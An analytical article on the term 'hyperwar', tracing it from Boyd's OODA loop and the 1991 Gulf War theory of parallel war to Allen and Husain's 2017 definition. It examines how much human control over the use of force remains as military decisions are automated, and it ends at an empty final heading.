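# Hyperwar: the history of the term and what it means for human control over the use of force

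## The decision loop and the place of people in it

Hyperwar is war so heavily automated that people make almost none of the decisions in it. The word is older, but John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, founder of the artificial intelligence company SparkCognition, gave it this meaning in 2017. In Husain and Allen's *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, people supply "broad, high-level inputs", and machines then plan, fight and adjust, making thousands of individual decisions on their own. They define hyperwar as war in which people are "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, or decision loop, a model of how a pilot, a ship or a whole army decides what to do.

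### Four steps, and a fuller drawing

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and colonel who died in 1997. It is usually drawn as a circle, with "act" leading back to "observe". A warship on patrol, for example, would go through this loop if a missile came at it low over the water.

Observing means taking in raw signals. The ship's radar picks up a small object, a receiver detects the beam of a homing radar, and another ship radios in a sighting. Orienting means working out what the signals mean. The object is fast and low, it holds a steady bearing, no friendly aircraft is due, and intelligence had reported a hostile launcher on that stretch of coast, so it is probably an anti-ship missile and this ship is probably its target. Deciding means choosing whether to fire an interceptor, rely on the close-range gun, launch decoys, turn the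 ship, or hold fire in case the object is a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Acting means carrying out the choice. The gun fires, and the missile breaks up, veers off, or keeps coming. Someone or something then has to observe again.

Boyd never drew the circle. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd (2018), *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a posthumous edition of the briefing slides, complains that it "grossly oversimplifies" the concept. Boyd had the phrase by the mid-1970s but was still describing a straight sequence of steps in 1989, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on a website about his ideas. He first needed a sketch in the early 1990s, for his last briefing, and the final version dates from June 1995.

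That version keeps the four steps but connects them differently. A printing error cut off part of the drawing in the 2018 book, and Air University's *Errata* has the corrected one. Observation takes in unfolding circumstances, outside information and the results of one's own earlier actions. These feed forward into orientation, where Boyd put five interacting things: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and the work of analysis and synthesis. On the ship these would include the navy's drills, the limits of human attention, and last week's false alarm, which has left the watch officer a little slow to believe the screen. Orientation feeds forward into the decision, which Boyd labelled a hypothesis, and the decision into action, which he labelled a test. Firing at the contact tests the guess that it is a missile and that gunfire will stop it. Feedback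 then runs to observation.

Two more arrows, both marked "implicit guidance and control", leave orientation and skip the decision box. One runs back to observation, because what a crew expects governs where it looks. The other runs straight to action, because a well-drilled gunner does not stop to choose. With these arrows orientation shapes every other step, and Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* accordingly describes it as the centre of the sketch. (Readers of Boyd disagree about how much he prized speed for its own sake.)

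The second arrow matters for the definition of hyperwar. Even on a ship with no automation, people take some actions from training, without deciding anything at that moment. A missing decision is therefore weak evidence that machines have displaced people. People also shape a machine's response long before the missile appears, because its "orientation" consists of thresholds that programmers set and examples that engineers trained it on, but they have not looked at this particular contact and judged it.

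In slides on the German blitzkrieg of the Second World War, Boyd gave each level of command, from platoon to theatre, its own cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, nested inside the cycle of the level above. Cycles are slower at higher levels because commanders there have more events to take into account. Fast small units therefore risked pulling the larger effort apart. Boyd's answer was to give junior commanders wide freedom within an overall scheme. He compared this arrangement to a contract in which the superior decides what the subordinate must accomplish, while the subordinate decides how to do it and may object if the mission looks unworkable. He thought this was possible only among officers who shared a common outlook, which took years of identical training to develop.

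In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain nests the loops differently. He treats each phase of the cycle as a cycle itself, with "small OODA loops curled up within larger ones", and war as an enormous number of perception, decision and action tasks running in parallel. Both pictures are useful, but Husain's makes war look like a mass of small tasks of the kind computers do well, while Boyd's keeps in view a chain of command in which slower loops set the purposes that faster ones serve.

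### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military automation classify systems by how much control a person has over their actions. A person is *in* the loop if the system cannot take an action until that person approves it, *on* the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and *out* of the loop if the person can do neither in time.

On the ship, the difference depends on how the crew has set up the gun. If the gun tracks the missile but waits for an operator to press a key before firing, the operator is in the loop. If it selects the missile and fires while the operator is ready to press a hold-fire switch, the operator is on the loop. If it fires and the engagement ends before anyone could have understood what was happening, the operator is out of the loop, even with a hold-fire switch.

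In *Hyperwar*, an article for the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, Steel (2021) gives a real system as an example of each term. Her example of a person on the loop is similar to the one above: the Phalanx, a gun that in its autonomous mode finds targets by radar, assesses the threat and fires independently. For a person in the loop, she gives Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose software searches drone footage for possible targets and passes them to people. Her third example, the LOCUST drone swarm, fits less well. She reasons that people have trouble controlling a swarm directly, but a swarm might still respond to an order to return even if nobody can steer each drone.

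These labels describe one action in one loop, and a single battle contains many. Military writers usually divide war into three levels. The tactical level is the fighting itself, the operational level is the campaign that links the fights together, and the strategic level is the use of force for a government's ends. The decision loop is not confined to the lowest of them. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Commoncog quotes in *Much Ado About the OODA Loop*, held that it can apply to the operational, strategic and political levels too. Suppose, then, that the ship belongs to a task group and its captain has switched the gun to automatic. The places of people might look like this:

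| Step | Tactical: gun against missile | Operational: the task group | Strategic: the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Out: the radar filters its own returns | On: software merges all ships' tracks, and officers can correct them | In: analysts vet each report |
| Orient | On: software labels the contact hostile, and an operator can relabel it | In: software ranks likely launch sites, and staff accept or reject each | In: advisers judge whether the attack was deliberate |
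| Decide | On: the gun picks its target, and an operator can hold fire | In: the admiral orders a strike on the launcher | In: ministers choose whether to retaliate further |
| Act | Out: the gun corrects its aim between rounds | On: uncrewed escorts steer to new stations, and crews can stop them | In: commanders confirm each order |

This arrangement is invented, and another navy might fill in half the cells differently. But no single label fits it, since "there was no human in the loop" would be true of half the cells and false of the other half. The captain's switch is hard to classify because turning it was a human decision, but one made in a slower loop that surrounds the gun's. The choices of where to sail and which directions the gun may fire in were also human decisions in that slower loop. If one person says the machine decided to fire and another says the captain did, they may agree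 on every fact and only be talking about different loops.

Writers on hyperwar disagree about which levels of decision-making will be automated. Steel expects machines to make the tactical decisions while strategic ones "remain the domain of humans". Husain and Allen describe a practically infinite supply of machine decision-making that is "tactical, operational, and strategic", though they still expect people to provide the broad inputs. Far more people would still make decisions in the war Steel describes.

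### Automation, autonomy and two kinds of system

Automation and autonomy overlap, and many writers use the terms interchangeably. In the narrow sense, automation means that a machine carries out a task by a procedure people fixed in advance, as when a motor turns a gun to follow a radar track. Autonomy means that the machine makes a choice people left open, such as which of six contacts to target first. The boundary is blurry because a fixed list of rules about speed, height and heading can also determine which contact to target.

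For weapons, governments have tended to avoid that puzzle by asking what the operator still does. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls a weapon system autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. The weapon does not have to be clever, so a gun that chose targets and fired according to a short list of rules would qualify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s, arguably qualifies too.

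The directive's categories do not exactly match the three positions of a person. Just Security matches a person in the loop roughly to what the U.S. Department of Defense calls a semi-autonomous weapon system, which engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A person on the loop comes closest to an "operator-supervised" system. But the department counts operator-supervised systems as a subset of autonomous ones, so the ship's gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon system even when a sailor is supervising it. A homing missile that guides itself after launch is still semi-autonomous, provided a person selected the target.

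Under the directive, the target an operator picks can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too general. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the target the operator selected.

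Whether a weapon operates autonomously can depend on policy as well as engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each attack. If so, the Altius is capable of running as an autonomous system but runs as a semi-autonomous one because its makers and users prefer it that way, and a change of procedure could make it autonomous. American policy would not automatically forbid that change. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that no rule requires a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite one. The directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser phrase than the "meaningful human control" that many critics of such weapons want. Its wording may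 soon change, since the White House has ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a person to approve, but does not fire weapons itself. Project Maven is one, so it is an odd example of a semi-autonomous weapon in Steel's list. A semi-autonomous weapon may include similar functions, such as pointing out possible targets to its operator, but software separate from any weapon appears to fall outside the directive, which exempts systems "that are not weapon systems". Newer products are harder to classify. Just Security cites Scale AI, an American company that promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan, test and execute actions in several steps as well as sort information. It finds it unclear which of the Pentagon's categories would cover such systems.

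### The kill chain

Both kinds of system perform tasks in what soldiers call the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to checking what the attack did to it. Just Security gives a short version: identify, track, engage. The American armed forces commonly use six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

Suppose the ship has survived and the admiral wants to destroy the launcher that fired the missile. Software *finds* it by searching satellite images and flagging a truck under a camouflage net. Analysts *fix* it by confirming what the truck is and establishing its exact position. Drones *track* it as it drives inland. The staff *target* it by choosing a weapon, checking who else is nearby, consulting the lawyers and obtaining approval. A missile then *engages* it, and the staff *assess* the result by comparing images from before and after.

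The stages of the kill chain correspond loosely to those of the decision loop. Finding, fixing and tracking are observation and orientation, targeting is the decision, engaging is the act, and assessment supplies the feedback. But a kill chain follows one target from start to finish, while a decision loop belongs to a commander or machine that may be working on many targets at once.

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets, and sometimes searches for them too. A decision-support system can do most of the work before an attack and still leave a person to approve the strike. According to Just Security, AI is already automating or advising on parts of the chain before and after the aiming and firing of weapons in the war in Iran. An officer who approves the strike on the launcher is in the loop by any of the definitions above, yet software may have found the launcher, ranked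 it above the other candidates and suggested the weapon. At the last stage, if software wrongly reports that the launcher was destroyed, the launcher drops off the target list without anyone deciding not to strike it again.

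## What the word meant before 2017

### The Second World War claim

In the text of their article carried by the U.S. Naval Institute (2018), Allen and Husain say that the word was already used in the Second World War, when it "implied the global nature and many concurrent theaters of war". They name no speaker, document or date before turning to what they want it to mean now, so the wartime sense rests on their assertion.

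Allen and Husain may be right that the word was used during the Second World War. A war fought at once in Europe, North Africa, the Atlantic and the Pacific could plausibly have been called a "hyperwar". But confirming this would require a speech, newspaper or staff paper from 1939 to 1945 that uses the word in this sense, and preferably several, since one journalist's coinage would not show that soldiers or officials used the term. The claim could also be an innocent mistake. *HyperWar: A Hypertext History of the Second World War* is an online archive, and its title suggests that the "hyper" comes from hypertext, the linked text of web pages. A reader who saw the word there could easily take it for a wartime term. Any connection between the archive and Allen and Husain's sentence is conjecture, though, and proving one would not settle whether anybody used the word in the 1940s.

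The later definition depends little on the answer. Allen and Husain think a future hyperwar may well spread across the world, but they say its global reach does not define it.

### Parallel war against Iraq

The documented sense of the word comes from the Gulf War. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and on 17 January 1991 a coalition led by the United States began Operation Desert Storm, 43 days of bombing that ended with about 100 hours of ground fighting. Commentators gave this war new names. Reason's *Cybernetic War* (1991) called it the first "cybernetic war", in which machines took the place of manpower. Thomas Kearney and Rosanne Bailey used "hyperwar" in an article for the trade paper Defense News, headlined "Combat Enters Hyperwar Era".

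*Hyperwar: The Legacy of Desert Storm*, an unsigned and undated draft chapter, takes the word from Kearney and Bailey. Its footnote leaves the date of their article blank, but the chapter's newest source is from February 1992, so Kearney and Bailey probably wrote within a year of the ceasefire. In the chapter, hyperwar combines a strategy of "decapitation" with precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft, which radar has trouble detecting. Decapitation means that the attacker tries to remove the enemy's leaders, cut their links to their forces, and destroy whatever they could use to retaliate.

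John Warden, a US Air Force colonel and the main architect of the air campaign plan, developed most of the theory behind this. He contributed an essay to Shultz and Pfaltzgraff (1992), *The Future of Air Power in the Aftermath of the Gulf War*, which came out of a conference in April 1991, about five weeks after the ceasefire. He calls the method parallel war in a later essay, first published in 1994 and reprinted in Schneider and Grinter (1998), *Battlefield of the Future*.

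In Warden's account, an attacker wants to make an enemy do something it does not want to do. The attacker can make resistance do the enemy more harm than it will accept, paralyse the enemy so that it cannot resist, or destroy it. Warden sets destruction aside as rare, difficult and morally fraught. To use the other two methods, the attacker has to understand the enemy as a system, which Warden always draws as five rings with leadership at the centre. Moving outward, the other rings are the essentials that keep the system running (for a state, electricity, oil, food and money), infrastructure such as roads and factories, the population, and the armed forces.

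He illustrates paralysis with a drug cartel. If the boss can no longer send messages to suppliers and dealers, they run out of money, lose their protection from rivals, and look for other work. The cartel stops selling drugs even though most of its members are unharmed.

Earlier wars mostly worked inwards from the outer ring, one set of targets after another. Warden explains that poor communications forced commanders to keep their men together, inaccurate weapons meant that they needed a great many of them, and movement was difficult. Attacking in sequence let the defender gather its defences and repair crews at the one or two places under attack. Parallel war removes that advantage by striking so many parts of the system at nearly the same time that it can neither defend nor repair itself. Warden compares it to death by a thousand cuts, since a defender that saves one target still has a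 hundred others hit.

Stealth and precision made this possible because they let an attacker divide its force. Bombers in the Second World War had to fly in large formations, both to break through the defences and to drop enough bombs for some to hit, and a large formation is hard to hide. A stealth aircraft can achieve surprise on its own, and one accurate weapon can replace thousands of inaccurate ones. Warden estimated that a state has only a few hundred vital strategic targets, with perhaps ten aim points each, or a few thousand in all.

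In the first 24 hours the coalition flew more than 1,300 combat sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), including over 800 strike sorties by fixed-wing aircraft, and the US Navy launched 106 Tomahawk cruise missiles. The draft chapter credits these figures to the Pentagon's interim report to Congress of July 1991. Warden writes that the coalition attacked over a hundred key targets within minutes, and three times as many targets on the first day as the American Eighth Air Force hit in Germany in all of 1943. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives numbers that fit his ratio, with 150 individual targets on the first day and about fifty "target sets" in 1943, but the comparison is loose because a set may contain several targets.

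The attacks then continued around the clock. Aircraft attacked at night and about 80 per cent of the cruise missile strikes came in daylight, so the Iraqis had no lull in which to make repairs. Guided weapons were a smaller part of the bombing than the theory might suggest, however. According to the draft chapter, they made up 6,520 of the 88,500 tons of bombs dropped, or about 7 per cent. Even if 80 to 90 per cent of them hit and only a quarter of the unguided bombs did, unguided bombs would still account for nearly four-fifths of the tonnage that hit its target.

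Richard Szafranski, another air force colonel, joined the two terms in "Parallel War and Hyperwar", also in Schneider and Grinter. In his account, hyperwar results when parallel attacks occur "with simultaneity or great speed", so "parallel" describes the pattern of the attack and "hyper" its tempo. Speed matters because the aim is to push the enemy system into shock before it can recover. Szafranski reports that Warden sometimes asked people to imagine 150 tornadoes striking the United States at once, so that no region could spare repair crews for another.

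The attacker wanted to break the enemy's decision loop. Iraqi radars would stop observing, headquarters would have no information to orient by, and orders would not arrive. Jeffrey Cooper, an analyst whom Szafranski quotes, expected an enemy in this position to manage only "uncoordinated preplanned actions". This older kind of hyperwar was already supposed to make human decisions disappear, but only on the enemy's side.

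### Civilians, first strikes and friendly fire

The draft chapter opens in an almost awed tone, then describes what the bombing did to Iraqi civilians. In earlier wars, bombs that missed their military targets often killed civilians. According to the chapter, the bombs that hit their targets did more harm in Iraq, because many of those targets were power stations.

Coalition aircraft flew over 200 sorties against electrical plants and over 500 against 28 oil targets. They completely destroyed more than half of Iraq's 20 generating sites and left only three untouched. On the sixth or seventh day the Iraqis shut down what remained of the national grid. Just after the war the country could produce 4 per cent of its pre-war electricity, and four months later 20 to 25 per cent. Without power, most Iraqis had no refrigeration, sewage treatment or purified water, and typhoid and cholera spread.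 A Harvard team that visited soon afterwards projected that more than 170,000 children under five would die within the year from the delayed effects.

The Pentagon replied in its interim report that some hardship was unavoidable, because planners could not cut the power to command posts and chemical weapons factories and leave it on for everybody else. This reasoning explains a first attack on a power station better than it explains repeated ones. The al-Hartha plant, which supplied Basra, Iraq's second-largest city, shut down completely after an attack on the first night. The coalition bombed it 13 times during the war, the last time half an hour before the ceasefire. It was reportedly a backup target for pilots who could not attack their main targets.

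The draft chapter traces such excess to the lack of losses. A commander who expects to lose aircraft has to decide whether a target is worth the risk, but over Iraq commanders rarely had to. In July 1990, war gamers at an American air base had identified about 30 strategic targets in Iraq. The list had grown to 400 sites by 17 January 1991, and it almost doubled after the bombing began. Many of these targets were also badly suited to the strategy. Hyperwar was supposed to bring a quick victory, but destroying a country's industry takes years to weaken its army. A government under attack can also give its forces whatever power and fuel remain and let civilians go without.

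If surprise matters this much, the side that waits may never recover. The draft chapter therefore predicted that leaders in a crisis would come under great pressure to strike first, especially because conventional weapons lack the psychological barrier that surrounds nuclear ones. It described a scenario in which bombers fly thousands of miles from their home bases to remove a threat before it becomes a crisis. Desert Storm is poor evidence for this pressure, since the coalition took five and a half months to assemble its forces, but the prediction was about weapons that would make such a build-up unnecessary.

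The evidence on friendly fire is thinner. It is plausible that many fast, accurate weapons in one place will sometimes hit their own side. But the draft chapter also claims that friendly fire caused a higher percentage of casualties in Desert Storm than in any other recorded war, and the footnote is only a reminder to find a source. The percentage would also be a misleading measure of the danger, because when the enemy inflicts very few casualties, even a small number from friendly fire makes up a large share of the total.

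### Paralysis and its limits

Intelligence could not keep up with the bombing. Aircraft reportedly struck several targets that earlier raids had destroyed, while pilots regularly flew past sites that later proved central to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Szafranski saw a related problem in the air tasking order, the schedule that matched aircraft to targets. The attacks were fast, but he thought staffs took so long to produce the order that it always directed attacks at an enemy that had since changed.

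Cutting Iraq's communications also worked against one of the campaign's own aims. Warden wanted the Iraqi leadership to weigh its losses and give in, but he also wanted to stop it from receiving and using information, and it is hard to do both. He concedes that Saddam Hussein failed for several weeks to grasp what the bombing was doing to him, partly because the first minutes of the attack had made damage reports so difficult to receive. Warden suggests that Saddam might have sued for peace on the first morning if he had understood. The planners had intended to send him accurate damage reports themselves but never managed it. Szafranski concludes, more harshly, that an enemy may not realise it is paralysed and may go on fighting. Wars tend to end when the losing side sees that it is about to lose something it values more than what it is fighting for, and an attack on communications can keep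 it from seeing this.

Szafranski thought the theory of parallel war had limited uses and was less new than its admirers believed, though he did not think it was wrong. The American plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, had long divided Soviet targets into leadership, nuclear forces, economy and industry, and other military forces, and aimed to hit them in one coordinated blow. A historian who worked on the air force's survey of the Gulf War told Szafranski that when he pointed out the resemblance to officers on the project, they answered that parallel war was "an Air Force idea" and the nuclear plan a "joint idea". The resemblance is real, but Szafranski granted that the change of weapons matters. Nuclear weapons may have deterred their owner from using them, and a government can use conventional ones with far fewer constraints.

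Szafranski also denied that the attacks on Iraq had been simultaneous. The opening strikes had to hit air defences so that other aircraft could get through, and strikes on the remaining targets followed. He saw this as serial war at a faster pace. Barry Schneider, one of the editors of the collection, answered that serial attacks may be parallel in effect if they come so close together that the enemy has no time to respond. Schneider's argument seems stronger, because the theory only needs the defender to be unable to react between strikes. But Szafranski countered that striking so rapidly takes an enormous force, which perhaps even the United States could assemble only against a small country.

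Warden thought Iraq might have been the country best prepared in the world for an attack, given what it had spent on protection and spare capacity, and he inferred that what worked there would probably work elsewhere. DiNardo and Hughes (1995), in *Some Cautionary Thoughts on Information Warfare*, instead called Iraq "the perfect enemy in the perfect environment". A senior officer from the air campaign told Szafranski that winning control of the air over Iraq had been about as hard as "shooting at a tethered goat". Iraq did have a modern air defence system and some 500,000 troops dug in around Kuwait. But by one estimate the coalition's non-stealth aircraft suffered only about one loss in 3,000 sorties, and a single lopsided war cannot show whether that was due to a brilliant attack or a feeble defence.

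An enemy that hides and adapts would be a better test, and Szafranski described what one might do. It could make its forces mobile, bury what it could not move, put command posts in schools and hospitals, and replace a few large computers and satellite dishes with thousands of small ones. When attacked, it could deliberately change its behaviour, for instance by switching off all visible electricity so that nobody could tell which power stations the bombs had knocked out. Terrorist and insurgent groups also have leaders and supplies, but an air planner may be unable to find them.

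Iraq demonstrated this on a small scale with its Scuds, ballistic missiles fired from mobile launchers. The theory was much better suited to attacking buildings than moving targets. Despite their technology and intelligence, DiNardo and Hughes write, the coalition forces "probably failed to find and kill" a single launcher. Advocates of air power had argued that the Scuds did not matter militarily. Szafranski thought this missed the point, because the missiles might have split the coalition if it had not been seen to hunt them.

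### Who made the decisions

People chose the targets in 1991, however much machines had reduced the need for soldiers. Planners drew up the lists, staffs wrote the air tasking orders, and commanders approved the campaign. The Los Angeles Times (1991) noted that each F-15 pilot relied on many others, including radar operators, electronic warfare specialists, intelligence officers and data analysts. It expected the proportion of such "mind workers" to keep growing. By this measure, the technology added people to the decision loop.

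People were in the loop at the tactical level as well. The draft chapter uses the phrase "man in the loop" for the guided weapons dropped on Iraq, because somebody in the air or on the ground had to mark the target, for example with a laser. One aircraft could therefore drop only one guided bomb on one target at a time, and human attention limited the pace of even this very fast war. Warden wanted quicker decisions too, and he proposed getting rid of most middle management and letting people at very low levels decide.

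The term was already linked to automation before 2017. The draft chapter ends by looking ahead to weapons that would not need prolonged human attention, so bombers could drop thousands of them in the time it had taken to drop a few dozen over Iraq. It also describes future munitions that would find and destroy moving armoured vehicles by themselves. These munitions would probably count as autonomous weapon systems today, but the chapter presents them as a way to make hyperwar more intense, not as a requirement for it. Human leaders would still choose whom to attack and when.

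Every sense of the word involves many things happening at once, though on very different scales. In the wartime sense, if it existed, whole theatres of war ran alongside each other for years. In the Gulf War sense, strikes hit one country's vital targets within minutes or a day. Allen and Husain mean sensors and weapons that machines coordinate almost instantly, and they write of swarms that "simultaneously attack the enemy throughout his operational depth", which is close to what Warden wanted from aircraft. They leave out the Gulf War sense when they explain the word's origin, although the U.S. Naval Institute had printed an edited version of Szafranski's essay in its magazine, *Proceedings*, in August 1995.

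Warden wanted to leave the enemy's commanders unable to decide anything, while his own side's planners, pilots and staffs went on making decisions as before. Allen and Husain's 2017 version of hyperwar adds the idea that the attacking force hands most of its own decisions to machines.

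## Allen and Husain's 2017 definition

"On Hyperwar", by Allen and Husain, appeared in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings* in July 2017. They expected hyperwar to emerge as several technologies matured together, including machine learning, small powerful computers, fast networks and drone swarms. In their definition, people are almost absent from the decision loop and, "as a consequence", each cycle takes almost no time.

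Just before the definition, Allen and Husain write that this kind of war is unique in its speed and its "concurrency of action", meaning that many forces act at the same moment under common coordination. Together, the two passages give three conditions for hyperwar: people make almost none of the decisions, responses are near-instant, and many coordinated actions happen at once.

Each condition can hold without the others. An uncrewed submarine that searched an ocean for months and attacked what it found would need no human decisions, but it would not be fast. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode responds almost instantly, but it is a single gun rather than many weapons acting at once. The strikes on Iraq in 1991 were highly concurrent, but people chose the targets. Allen and Husain never explicitly say that a war must meet all three conditions, but they probably mean this, because they describe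 hyperwar as "beyond what has been seen before" and each condition alone has precedents.

They then predict four changes.

### Unlimited command, and the tired judges

Allen and Husain call the first change "infinite, distributed command and control capacity". Until now a decision to act has needed a human mind, which has limited speed, attention and stamina. Software does not tire, and anyone can copy it onto cheap hardware, so an army's capacity to make decisions could grow with the number of computers it has. "Infinite" is an exaggeration, because computers also need power and data, but adding a computer is much quicker than training a staff officer.

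As evidence of human limits, Allen and Husain write that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman showed how a lack of glucose could make judges decide appeals incorrectly. Most of this is wrong. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso did the study, which looked at 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges on prisoners' requests for early release. According to Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Kahneman handled the study as an editor at the journal and then retold it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to almost none at the end, then returned to about 65 per cent after a food break. These rates cannot show which rulings were incorrect, and the researchers cautiously suggested mental fatigue as the cause of the pattern.

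The order of the cases may also explain the drop. Two critics interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually went last. The original researchers replied that the drop remained when they allowed for lawyers, but they did not report how much of it remained.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, then simulated a judge who never gets tired but avoids starting a case that looks too long to finish before the break. In the real data, favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. With five minutes left, 46 per cent of the unfavourable cases would still fit, but only 12 per cent of the favourable ones. Since 36 per cent of all cases were favourable, only about one in eight of the cases that still fit would be favourable. The simulated drop in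 favourable rulings was about as large as the real one, so the real drop is poor evidence that the judges were hungry, though they may have been.

Allen and Husain's argument would lose little without the example of the hungry judges, since people clearly do get tired and cannot watch a hundred screens at once. It is harder to establish whether a machine would make fewer or less serious mistakes than a tired person. Chatziathanasiou similarly criticizes legal writers for citing the hungry judges to make software look attractive, even though software can introduce its own biases and judges may trust it too much.

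### Concurrency, and a battlefield in cells

Allen and Husain base their second change on the idea that an attacker only needs to be stronger than the enemy in one place, for long enough to win there before help arrives. Finding such a place means working out how the enemy might reinforce and resupply it, and the attacker must then pick targets, manoeuvre and direct fire. Allen and Husain think machines could do all of this at once, so that a scattered force could repeatedly gather, strike and scatter.

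In his later article for the journal PRISM, Husain sketches how a machine might choose the place. Military planners already use "correlation of forces" calculators, which compare the strength of the two sides. Husain would divide the battlefield into cells, each covering a piece of ground and a span of time, and compare the two sides in each cell. Software would use sensors to count the weapons in a cell and work out how far each could strike in the time allowed. It would then look for the plan that moves friendly forces least, destroys the most enemy forces and loses the fewest friendly ones.

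In this invented example, four cells form a square, with A and B above C and D. All units are equally strong. A Blue unit can reach an adjacent cell, but not the diagonal one, in ten minutes, while a Red unit needs an hour.

| Cell | Red units | Blue units before | Blue-to-Red ratio before | Blue units after | Blue-to-Red ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 8 | 2.0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
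| C | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Whole battlefield | 16 | 10 | 0.63 | 10 | 0.63 |

Blue starts weaker in every cell. It moves everything from B and C into A, where it outnumbers Red two to one. If it destroys the four Red units there and loses one of its own before Red can send help, the totals become nine against twelve, and it can try again elsewhere. Even on this tiny battlefield, ten units that can each stay put or move to either of two neighbouring cells have 59,049 possible combinations of moves. A good planner would spot Blue's move by eye, but Husain is right that nobody could do the same for thousands of cells whose contents keep changing.

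But the advantage is fragile. If three of the Red units in B are missile launchers that can hit A within ten minutes, they count in A too, and Blue's lead there shrinks from eight against four to eight against seven. If Blue's sensors instead missed five camouflaged units in A, Blue is outnumbered there. Blue has also abandoned B and C. There could be a hospital in B, and the calculation would not include it unless a person had decided beforehand to give that cell a value, which is possibly the most important decision in the battle.

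Husain suggests that the software could improve by playing against itself millions of times. This would make it very good at beating opponents that choose moves the way it does, but a real enemy may not. The calculation also doesn't require taking humans out of the loop. A commander could approve the move into A like any other staff recommendation, provided the ratios stayed the same for long enough.

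### Simpler logistics and copied skills

The third change is that machines would be easier to supply. An army has to feed, clothe and protect its soldiers and evacuate the wounded, while Allen and Husain say autonomous drones would mainly need energy and ammunition. The drones would use little energy until they went into action, and their owners could write off any they lost. A larger share of the force could therefore fight. Allen and Husain want the drones to be autonomous because remote control adds a delay, the enemy can jam the link, and the pilot still suffers the stress of war.

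This seems too optimistic. In their next prediction, Allen and Husain expect AI assistants to help people maintain and repair equipment, so they must also expect to need mechanics and spare parts. Jamming would also remain a problem, because drones need links to coordinate. Allen and Husain partly allow for this by putting some of the decision-making software on each drone. A jammed swarm might well keep fighting, but it would struggle to maintain the "perfect" coordination they promise in the second change.

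Their fourth change is "instant mission adaptation". A fighter pilot takes years to train, and the skill is lost when the pilot dies. An AI pilot's skill is a file that its owners can copy to every aircraft they have. They can also swap files to turn a drone trained to attack air defences into an expert at fighting other aircraft, and they can sacrifice a drone without losing the file. As precedents, Allen and Husain point to programs that learned the board game Go by trial and error and to self-driving cars that share what one of them has learned. The United States has long been able to pay for better training than its enemies, and Husain told Fifth Domain in August 2017 that he expected that advantage to shrink.

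This is the best supported of the four predictions, because engineers copy software all the time. But copying a skill also copies its faults, so if an enemy found a paint pattern that made one drone overlook a tank, the pattern would fool every drone running the same file until somebody retrained the software. The comparison with Go is also too favorable, since Go, unlike war, has fixed rules and lets both players see the whole board.

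### Two attacks on a destroyer

The U.S. Naval Institute article opens with a story set on 2 January 2018, six months after publication. A cyber attack has locked the crew of an American destroyer out of its defensive weapons and disabled the ship's sensors, so the ship does not detect an incoming swarm of drones. The drones attack in waves, work together, and seem to be aimed at specific parts of the ship. The crew gets some of the defences back but has only seconds for each decision. Within minutes the ship is burning and flooding, and the wounded captain orders the crew to abandon it.

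On 28 May 2027 another swarm attacks a better-equipped ship, the fictional USS *Infinity*. Software blocks the cyber attack within microseconds, infers that a physical attack will follow, warns the rest of the fleet, and sends the crew to battle stations without human approval. The captain puts on an augmented-reality headset, checks that his weapons are ready, and releases the ship's antiswarm batteries "with a sweep of his hand". Drones launch and fight the attackers on their own, giving low priority to likely decoys. The weapons officer then activates the close-range defences. Three strikes still damage the ship, and the third kills and wounds sailors and starts fires. Software reroutes power around the damage while the captain checks his crew's condition through wearable sensors and considers who can replace the officers he has lost.

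Afterwards the captain reflects that people nearly endangered the ship at almost every point where they had to act or decide. Allen and Husain say he is the first American commander to have fought in hyperwar. But even in their illustration, people authorise the defence. Someone has given the captain wide authority to engage because of the raised threat level, his weapons officer makes a separate decision to fire, and no antiswarm drone takes off until the captain moves his hand. He is in the loop for the launch but appears to be out of it when each drone picks its target, since Allen and Husain mention no way for him to call the drones back.

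The story does not support the captain's harsh view of his crew. Allen and Husain describe no moment when a slow human decision lets an attacker through, though an automatic launch might have met the swarm farther from the ship. Comparing the two ships does not settle the matter either, because they differ in much more than who decides. The first has lost its sensors and apparently has no antiswarm drones. If its crew had had working sensors and interceptors they could launch at the press of a button, they might have saved it too. The stories make a good case for better defences but a weaker one for taking people out of decisions.

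### What the definition leaves open

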